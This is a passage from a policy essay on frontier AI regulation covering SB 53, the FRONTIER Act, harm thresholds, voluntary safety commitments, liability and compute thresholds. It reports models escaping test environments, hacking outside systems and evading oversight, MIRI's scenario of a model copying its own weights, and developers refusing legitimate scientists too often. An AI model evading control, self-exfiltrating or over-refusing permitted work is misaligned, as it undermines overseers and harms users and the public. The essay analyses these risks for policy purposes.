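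California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, has a fuller definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm above a set size in a single incident. The model must be doing at least one of these things:

- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
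- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) repeats most of this but rewrites the first item to cover "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon. Including cyber weapons closes a gap in SB 53, whose definition might not cover a person who has a model write destructive software and then launches it personally, because a human is in charge.

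The phrase "not publicly available" is closer to the idea of uplift than "expert-level" because it compares the model with other sources rather than with a person. Suppose a model helps a beginner correct an elementary laboratory mistake. A specialist would find the advice basic, so it may not be expert-level, but there may be no website that answers the question. The FRONTIER Act would cover such help more easily than SB 53.

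But under the federal wording, a developer could argue that a model's assistance is publicly available once the model is on sale. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would leave the clause with almost nothing to cover. A stronger argument might be that a rival's open-weight model already gives the same help. The bill's separate exclusion for public information rules out comparisons with other foundation models, but the clause on assistance does not. If this argument succeeded, one careless open-weight release could loosen the rules for every other developer.

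### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set the same harm threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses. An earlier version of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Neither text counts a fall in share prices as property damage.

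These numbers refer to a risk of harm, so a developer's duties can begin before anyone has died. They exclude some serious attacks, such as the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill, well short of the casualty figure. The harm must also come from a single incident, so small attacks by different people would not be counted together, even if all the attackers had used the same model.

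Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reported that a draft bill from Anthropic uses the same figures. Critics quoted in the coverage, including Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), objected that this lets technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts". The objection is stronger when the figures limit what the government may do than when they limit what a developer must plan for. Anthropic's draft would let the government act against advanced models only when the risks are imminent and catastrophic. The FRONTIER Act uses its definition similarly. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the bill's emergency power as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

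The figures are also much lower than the second premise requires. Insurers pay for airliner crashes that kill far more than 50 people, and the largest AI companies could afford damages on that scale. A law that followed the premise strictly would impose duties only where thousands of people could die. The lower limit is easier to defend as a margin for error, since nobody can reliably predict whether a future attack would kill 50 people or 5,000. Governments also certify aircraft before they fly, so the ability to compensate victims has never been the only consideration.

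### Trying the definitions on hard cases

A vaccine researcher might ask a model how a virus escapes the immune system. Neither definition forbids an answer, because both concern the risk that the model creates across all its users. But the developer often cannot distinguish the researcher from someone who asks the same question with harmful intent, and a cautious company may refuse both. Both texts exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, which would probably cover a scientist in a federal laboratory. The exclusion does not cover universities or drug companies. If the research accidentally produced a dangerous pathogen, the CBRN clause would probably not apply, because nobody intended to make a weapon. The Center for Health Security wants legislation to prevent the accidental creation of such pathogens as well.

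Both texts exclude information that people could already find "in a substantially similar form" without a foundation model. California's legislators added this exclusion, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The exclusion is sensible because a developer should not have to answer for what anyone can read in a library. But a model can gather public facts from a hundred sources, discard the wrong ones and organize the rest into a plan that may not exist anywhere else.

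The word "form" suggests that the exclusion does not cover such a plan. A developer would argue that rearranging public facts adds no information. The trial by Zhang and colleagues suggested that much of novices' uplift on screen comes from finding and digesting published work, and the developer's reading would put most of that uplift outside the law.

A model that supplies one step among many can still meet either definition, because its contribution to the harm only has to be material. Neither definition explains what "materially" means. The contribution clearly qualifies if the attacker could not have managed the step alone, but probably does not if the model only saved an afternoon's reading. An attacker could also divide the work among several companies' models, asking each a question that looks innocent. No developer would see the whole plan, and each could call its own share immaterial.

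The same word matters when a model works with other software, because both texts exclude the resulting harm if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to operate a biological design tool. If the chatbot only passes on instructions, the exclusion should apply. If it chooses the inputs, interprets the results and corrects the design, its contribution is probably material. The larger gap is that the design tool itself will usually be too small and too specialised to be a frontier model under either text, so neither law would require anyone to assess it, even if it did all the dangerous work.

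### Too narrow or too broad

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, answered the senators' request for comments in May 2024. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it dealt only with misuse by people. A model might also cause harm that neither its developer nor its user intended, for example by launching a cyberattack to obtain resources or by copying its own weights to a less secure place. This could happen during training or internal testing, before any release review. MIRI therefore asked for mandatory tests of model autonomy, both during development and before deployment.

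MIRI acknowledged that testing a model for autonomy is harder than testing it for misuse. Experts test for misuse by listing the most dangerous actions and checking whether a person with the model can carry them out. Testing for autonomy requires knowing the full range of a model's abilities, and MIRI wrote that the science for establishing this was missing. It wanted more research before models became more capable. A legislator might instead conclude that a legal duty to test for autonomy would be premature.

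A CBRN-only rule can be incomplete without being a bad rule. MIRI's objection would be stronger if a narrow law left Congress unwilling to act further, or if it stopped states from addressing the other risks. But a broad definition of catastrophic risk may limit states more than a narrow one. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, so states could no longer regulate as they choose any risk that Congress adds to the definition.

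Other critics think that even rules limited to CBRN risks invite overreach. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, warns that rules with too broad a scope burden fairly harmless models, though it adds that too narrow a scope misses dangerous ones. The right scope is especially hard to set in biology, where so much knowledge is dual-use. A developer risks a penalty if it allows a dangerous answer but loses at most a customer if it turns away a legitimate scientist, so developers are likely to refuse too often, even if regulators never misuse their powers.

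The limits on size, material contribution and public information answer part of this objection. The FRONTIER Act goes further by treating mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so help with vaccines would count in the model's favour. In practice, the assessor would have to weigh hypothetical medical discoveries against hypothetical attacks. Critics can also point out that definitions tend to broaden, citing the addition of cyber weapons to SB 53's wording. But California's legislators narrowed their bill considerably before passing it, so broadening is not inevitable.

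### Why recent texts go wider

Biden's 2023 executive order already listed cyberattacks and the evasion of human control alongside CBRN weapons. Later drafters borrowed from one another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the definition of catastrophic risk in the Great American AI Act, a federal draft, largely matched those in recent state laws. The FRONTIER Act's exclusions follow SB 53 almost word for word.

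An expert report commissioned by California's governor found in 2025 that evidence had grown for both CBRN risks and loss of control. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, quotes the report in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, most visibly among Trump administration officials. Bullock calls the model's cyber capabilities unprecedented.

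A hack in July involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) attributes it to what it calls a rogue model and describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought new language on containing models in response to the hack, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups cited models that had escaped human oversight when it asked the Senate for binding standards, in a letter that ARI (2026) published.

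The outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, followed in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The incidents that drew Congress's attention in 2026 were therefore mostly about hacking and control. Sponsors of a bill that left both out would have to explain why it ignored the events that prompted it.

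A CBRN-only rule would probably not be easier to pass now than a broader one. The senators' four-risk framework did not become law, but three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, the changes made to satisfy opponents removed a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but left cyberattacks and loss of control in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. Opponents seem to have cared more about who would have to comply, and at what cost, than about how many kinds of catastrophe the bill covered.

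A narrower rule would be easier to apply in some respects. Governments already employ specialists in each type of weapon, and evaluators know roughly which abilities to look for. Loss of control is harder to test, for the reasons MIRI gave. Cyberattacks may be easier to test than biological weapons, because evaluators can check whether a model can break into a practice network, but nobody can responsibly test a biological weapon from start to finish. Ease of testing is therefore a reason to exclude loss of control, but not cyberattacks.

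Legislators can set different rules for different risks. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* covers CBRN threats and harmful autonomous behaviour but has no separate category for human-directed cyberattacks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with matching safeguards for each level. A law could likewise require tested safeguards against CBRN misuse now, and ask developers only to report their findings on loss of control until the tests for it improve.

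## Why voluntary commitments and liability may not be enough

The third premise of the argument is that some developers would not install safeguards unless the law required them to. If every developer would install them anyway, a legal duty would achieve little. Promises, reputation and the fear of lawsuits may lead most companies to install safeguards, but an attacker needs only one capable model without them.

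### Two developers and one attacker

A simple calculation shows why a company might skip precautions that are worth their cost. Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally capable models, and an attacker will use whichever model lacks safeguards. Precautions cost each developer $10 million a year. The expected harm is zero if both developers take them and $100 million a year if either doesn't. Each developer bears 4% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and the public bears the rest. The figures are invented, and the table gives yearly costs in millions of dollars.

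| | B takes precautions | B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes precautions** | A 10, B 10, public 0 | A 14, B 4, public 92 |
| **A skips them** | A 4, B 14, public 92 | A 4, B 4, public 92 |

Company A does better by skipping precautions, whatever B does. A pays $4 million a year instead of $10 million if B is careful, and $4 million instead of $14 million if B is careless. B faces the same choice, so both skip precautions. The total cost is then $100 million a year, compared with $20 million if both were careful. A pact between the two companies would not help, because both pay less when neither is careful, and only the public loses.

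The result changes if each developer bears 15% of the harm. When B is careful, A now pays 10 if it takes precautions and 15 if it doesn't, so A is careful too. But when B is careless, A's precautions don't prevent any harm, and A pays 25 with them and 15 without. Each developer therefore takes precautions only if it expects the other to. Both prefer the outcome where both are careful, so a promise can change what they do if each believes the other. In general, developers skip precautions that cost more than their own share of the harm, and when precautions cost less than that share, they take them only if they trust each other to do the same.

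An enforced rule adds an expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authority detects the breach. Suppose the shares are again 4% and the expected penalty is $12 million. Skipping precautions now costs A $16 million whatever B does, while taking them costs $10 million or $14 million, so A takes them. The expected penalty deters a company with a careless rival from skipping precautions only if it exceeds their full cost of $10 million. If the authority detects only half of all breaches, the fine must therefore be more than $20 million.

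This sketch leaves out that real safeguards are imperfect, that careful companies may win customers, and that most executives would not want to contribute to a massacre, whatever the profit. It also assumes that the law can reach both developers. A third developer abroad, or one that has already published its model weights, would still give the attacker an option, however large the fine.

### The Seoul commitments and company frameworks

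In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had negotiated. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The companies were to publish these plans, now usually called safety frameworks, before the next summit, in February 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of a leading family of open-weight models, did not sign. Each company set its own thresholds, and no outside body could penalize one that broke its commitments.

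The commitments had some effect. Before the summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only large developers with published frameworks. By March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one. But xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that date, and published it in August 2025, after releasing its Grok 4 model.

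Safety reports on individual models have also come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model's testing, about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations may be reasonable, but each company decided for itself when its promise applied.

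Some later revisions of the frameworks respond to the position A faces in the table when B skips. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirmed that the risk had changed and publicly announced the adjustment. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company gave up that unilateral commitment, arguing that if careful companies stopped, less careful ones would set the pace.

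Other changes made the frameworks stronger. Anthropic's 2026 revision added regular public risk reports. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that manipulate people and began to require safety reviews for some large internal deployments. Frameworks can be expected to change as developers learn more about their models, but nobody outside a company can refuse a change that weakens its framework.

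Reports from September 2026 provide evidence both for and against relying on companies to restrain themselves. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues, although no law required it to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times report from the next day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The two decisions involved different models and different risks, but they suggest that a company's caution can vary considerably from one year to the next, even under the same leadership.

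### Government testing by agreement

On May 5, 2026, CAISI, the US government body that tests frontier models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for joint research and for testing before and after release, and they allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so refusals are less likely to hide what a model can do.

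CAISI can tell a developer what it finds, but it has no statutory power to order a change or delay a release. NIST writes of "driving voluntary product improvements". The new agreements add to earlier partnerships, which CAISI and the developers renegotiated to reflect the current administration's instructions, so the terms can change with the government. The companies NIST named do not include Meta or any Chinese developer.

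A month later, Trump signed the order on early access to new models. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. The May draft would have allowed up to 90, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

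Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access before other trusted partners receive the model, and may help choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance before release, so a developer can decline to take part without breaching any requirement.

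The order relies on incentives instead. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that early participants may gain credibility with national security agencies and influence over who gets early access. These benefits are attractive to a company that wants to work with the government, but much less so to one that plans to publish its weights or has no American customers.

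Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the scheme works. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that it was still unpublished. The tests should stay secret because a published list of dangerous capabilities could guide an attacker, but that reason does not apply to the names of the developers taking part.

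### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 is broader than the June order because it covers biosecurity and chemical threats as well as hacking, but its listed risks do not include radiological or nuclear weapons. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to: internal controls, a separate internal team that checks whether those controls work, an external auditor, and a board committee that must make sure the company fixes any problems. The controls apply during training as well as after release.

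The accord runs to fewer than 400 words and states no mechanism for holding a company liable for a breach, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Eric Barbry, a French lawyer whom AFP interviewed, asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He added that companies cannot just dismiss such a code while calls for regulation are growing. A company that falsely claimed to be complying could also face a case under US consumer law, which forbids deceiving customers, or securities law, which forbids misleading investors. Such a case would be about the false statement, and a company that openly withdrew from the accord would not have deceived either group.

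More than 30 people sat at the table with Trump that day, and six companies signed the accord. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, so a company can join one arrangement without joining another. No developer outside the United States signed the accord.

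The accord had no dates until December 3, when the signatories met the administration's "Super Intelligence Force". Trump had announced this group in October, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and including Vice President JD Vance (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

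These dates will make it easier to see who has kept the promise. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each company writes its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. An auditor who finds a serious gap in the protections against biological misuse can tell the directors, but the accord gives no public authority the right to act on the finding. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

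### The defence of voluntary measures

The best argument for voluntary measures is speed. The accord went from a conversation at a state dinner to six signatures in about a week, and its first deadlines fall three months later. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the duties on general-purpose models first applied in August 2025, by which time the models had changed greatly.

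Defenders also worry about writing immature practice into law. A statute passed in 2023 would probably have copied that year's ideas, such as the ill-fitting size requirement in Biden's executive order. The company frameworks have since gone through several versions, partly because earlier ones drew distinctions that did not work. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that innovation includes better ways to make models safe.

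Supporters of binding rules can accept much of this. A law can require developers to test for CBRN capabilities and leave the details, including which tests to use, to an agency that updates them. An agency update is slower than a company rewriting its own policy, but much faster than passing a new statute each time. The risk of locking in bad practice is serious for detailed technical rules but fairly small for a general duty to test, report and protect.

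The access CAISI already has is a stronger argument for voluntary commitments. Developers have let government scientists test unreleased models with the safeguards removed, though no statute required it. If testing were mandatory, their lawyers might advise them to hand over only what the law demands. That is a real drawback, but it depends on how the law is written, and other industries cooperate with their inspectors well beyond the legal minimum. The 40 evaluations also cover only developers that were willing to be tested, while the third premise is about unwilling developers.

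Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). A week before the industry accord, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, asked for mandatory tests and outside reviews of the leading models. The United States, China, Britain and France, where most of the leading developers work, did not join them, according to AFP.

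The record supports the third premise, with one reservation. Voluntary arrangements have produced published plans, government tests and now a promise of outside audits, mostly from companies that were already fairly careful. Even those companies have missed deadlines and loosened commitments when competition made them harder to keep, and each arrangement lacks several capable developers. These lapses show that promises are unreliable, but none is known to have contributed to a CBRN attack, so the record doesn't show how much danger they have caused.

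### Paying for the harm afterwards

Liability is the obvious alternative, because it raises the share of the harm that a developer bears. If courts could always make a careless developer pay for all the harm it caused, each company in the example above would compare $10 million for precautions with $100 million for skipping them, and would take the precautions without a regulator requiring it. It could also choose the cheapest effective precautions, which it probably knows better than any official.

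Liability may not give a developer enough reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer is worth $2 billion, and its carelessness adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is 0.1% of $2 billion, or $2 million a year. From a purely financial point of view, it should spend no more than that on prevention. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

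The problem is smaller for the richest developers. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu, while warning investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company of that size has a great deal to lose. However, its valuation is not cash it could use to pay damages, and it would collapse as the lawsuits arrived. Liability works worst on smaller developers whose models are only slightly behind the best, and they may be the most tempted to spend too little on safeguards.

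To win damages, victims of an attack would have to prove that the model caused their loss. This could be hard because the attacker might be dead or have used several models, and an open-weight model running on a private computer leaves no record with its developer. Many courts would also treat the attacker's crime as the real cause and not hold the developer liable for supplying a tool.

Even perfect evidence about average uplift might not be enough for victims to win a liability case. Suppose that models multiplied the success rate of attacks by 1.4, the pooled estimate from the Active Site trial. Of every 14 attacks that succeeded with a model's help, 10 would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that any one of them depended on the model is 4 in 14, or 29%. Civil courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not, so on these statistics alone every victim would lose, even though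 more than a quarter of the successful attacks would have failed without the model. Victims could win on such statistics only if the model more than doubled the success rate. Conversation logs could help in an individual case by showing exactly what help the attacker received, but only if the developer had kept them.

Legislators could fix some of these problems. Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm its model caused even if it had taken reasonable care, so victims would no longer have to prove negligence. They would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, unless the law also let courts award damages in proportion to the probability that it did, 29% in this example. Compulsory insurance would help cover damages that exceed a developer's assets. It would also give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless developers more, as they do with factories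 and fire risk. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed combining strict liability and compulsory insurance with extra damages in smaller cases where the developer's conduct could have led to a catastrophe too large to insure.

Insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none from CBRN attacks aided by foundation models. They might refuse to cover developers, or exclude terrorism and mass-casualty weapons from their policies. American nuclear power offers a precedent for binding rules, since Congress requires reactor operators to have a licence as well as insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, and the law caps their total liability.

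Compulsory insurance is a binding rule, because some authority has to check that developers are covered and penalize those that are not. Critics who propose it have in effect conceded that the law must act before an attack. They still disagree with supporters of the third premise about whether insurers or officials should judge the precautions. Critics who propose only strict liability concede less, but their proposal does not solve the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer cannot pay damages that exceed its assets.

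### Why companies ask for rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both called for binding rules in June 2026, and OpenAI did so again in September. Both companies then signed the voluntary accord. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start" and said the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

The two-developer example suggests an honest reason for these requests. If a company wants to be careful but fears that a rival will not be, it gains from a rule that binds them both. A company that already pays for safeguards gains even more, because its own costs barely change while its competitors' costs rise.

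There is reason to be suspicious when large AI companies support binding rules, because the rules can benefit them. Unlike small rivals, they can spread the cost of lawyers, testers and auditors over billions of dollars in revenue. They can also afford to help write the rules, and a federal law may free them from stricter state laws. Anthropic's own draft bill, with its narrow emergency power, would leave the company a good deal of freedom.

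There is clear evidence that the largest companies influence AI policy. According to reports that Stan describes, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Industry leaders also reportedly helped to delay the May order, which came back with a shorter period of government access. In these cases, their influence favoured weaker or voluntary duties. If binding rules were mainly a way for incumbents to keep out competitors, more of them would probably be lobbying for strict rules, and Meta and Nvidia would probably have drafted a statute.

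The companies do not all want the same thing, so it is better to judge a proposal by its contents than by who supports it. If a bill requires only what its corporate backers already do, most of the new burden falls on their rivals, which gives the backers a competitive motive to support it. That motive is weaker if the bill would also make them change their own conduct, such as by accepting an auditor they did not choose or waiting for a test result before release.

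## Which models and developers the rules would cover

A binding rule has to cover every foundation model that could materially help with a CBRN weapon, without burdening developers of the many that could not. Legislators can set the scope by training compute, developer size, tested capabilities, or type of training data. The main laws and bills combine at least two of these.

### Counting operations

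Training compute is a popular measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins. A common estimate needs only two numbers:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model weights, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

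Training a model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10^11) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to need extra safety duties, but below the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order, California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

Now suppose the developer adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The model now crosses the FRONTIER Act's threshold, because the text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. SB 53 also counts them, but a law that counted only the original run would not cover this model.

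The same wording creates a difficulty for small companies. Suppose a start-up spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning another company's model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. If the original run counts, the start-up may have become a frontier developer. If a court decided that only the start-up's own computing counts, almost anyone who altered a published model would escape the rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. That threshold would exempt the start-up, but it would generally also exempt a company that removed a model's safeguards, because doing so takes far less compute.

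### Revenue and spending

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as any organisation that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It also sets two higher tiers based on a developer's finances over the previous 36 months. Each tier has two financial thresholds, and a developer must meet both to enter it.

| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Duties added at this tier |
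|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model it deploys; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body for continuing assessment |

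The figures include affiliates, so a company can't avoid a tier by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. They come from the bill as introduced in July 2026 and may change. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

Another sponsor, Scott Franklin, explained the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer's size is a good guide to what it can afford but a poor one to how dangerous its model is. Tiers based on size also place the lightest requirements on smaller developers, for whom liability works least well.

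An earlier federal draft set its thresholds by revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would have had no duties under it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, praises the FRONTIER Act for fixing this and estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. But the higher tiers still require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that had spent $8 billion and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier. If it used its model only internally, it would have no deployment to report on and would need no safety framework, although it would still have to report serious incidents. SB 53 leaves a similar gap, since its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Congress could close the gap in the federal bill by requiring developers to meet either the revenue or the spending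 threshold instead of both.

### Thresholds that can only rise

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would administer the FRONTIER Act, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The bill nevertheless requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and excludes the others. The Under Secretary must consider more efficient algorithms and hardware and changes in training costs when setting them.

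Those instructions will often point towards a lower compute threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate it falls by a factor of eight in two years, which is the longest the Under Secretary may wait between reviews. A developer could then match a model that had taken 10^26 operations with only 1.25 × 10^25, well below the threshold, and the Under Secretary could do nothing about it. The estimate concerns general language ability, so the compute needed for knowledge relevant to weapons may not fall as quickly.

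One argument for raising the threshold is that, as chips become cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover many developers far behind the frontier. If the purpose of the law is to monitor the few most capable models, whose abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise as those models advance.

This reasoning is much weaker for CBRN risks. The knowledge needed to make an existing weapon does not increase when AI models improve. A model that could supply it in 2026 could still do so in 2030, even if it were an ordinary product by then. It would give less uplift only if the same help had become easy to get elsewhere, which the rules are meant to prevent. For these risks, the compute threshold should probably fall over time.

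The Canary Institute's commentary proposes letting the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold instead of raising it. A power to move it in both directions would suit the bill's own criteria better, and the European Commission already has one under the AI Act. As the bill is written, probably only a new act of Congress could reverse a mistaken increase. The sponsors seem to have wanted to limit official discretion, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". They have some reason to, because an official who could lower the threshold freely could bring in thousands of companies that Congress never considered. Congress could prevent that by setting a minimum, such as 10^25. The bill already delays any change by at least 180 days, which would give newly covered developers time to prepare.

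### What compute misses

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, roughly 2% of the American threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the teacher's training probably does not count toward the student's total, because the student is a new model and not a modified version of the teacher.

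The EU's count also includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data. If a teacher model with 500 billion parameters generated all 5 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, this would add 5 × 10^24 operations. The total would be 7.1 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold. Student models usually retain less specialised knowledge than their teachers, which reduces the danger. But a student that concentrates on one subject may retain much of the teacher's knowledge of it, and a small model fine-tuned on specialist material can outperform a much larger general model in that speciality.

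Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses after deployment. Many models give better answers when they work on a question for longer, so two models with the same training compute can differ considerably in how capable they are in use.

### Biological design tools

A lower compute threshold would not by itself bring biological design tools under the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers only foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data and designed for general output, so a model trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside the bill at any size.

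Biden's executive order was the main American attempt to cover biological models with a compute threshold. It required developers to report models trained primarily on biological sequence data if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. ESM3, a large protein model announced in 2024, exceeded this with about 10^24 operations. Evo, a genome model from the same year, had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, well below the threshold.

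Yet Evo is one of the better arguments for oversight. Its creators left some viral data out of its training as a precaution and then published the weights. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) reports that within weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned the model on data from viruses that infect humans. The viruses belonged to a harmless family, so this was not misuse. But it shows that once a model's weights are public, others may be able to undo a precaution taken in training, and that this can happen as easily with a small model as with a large one.

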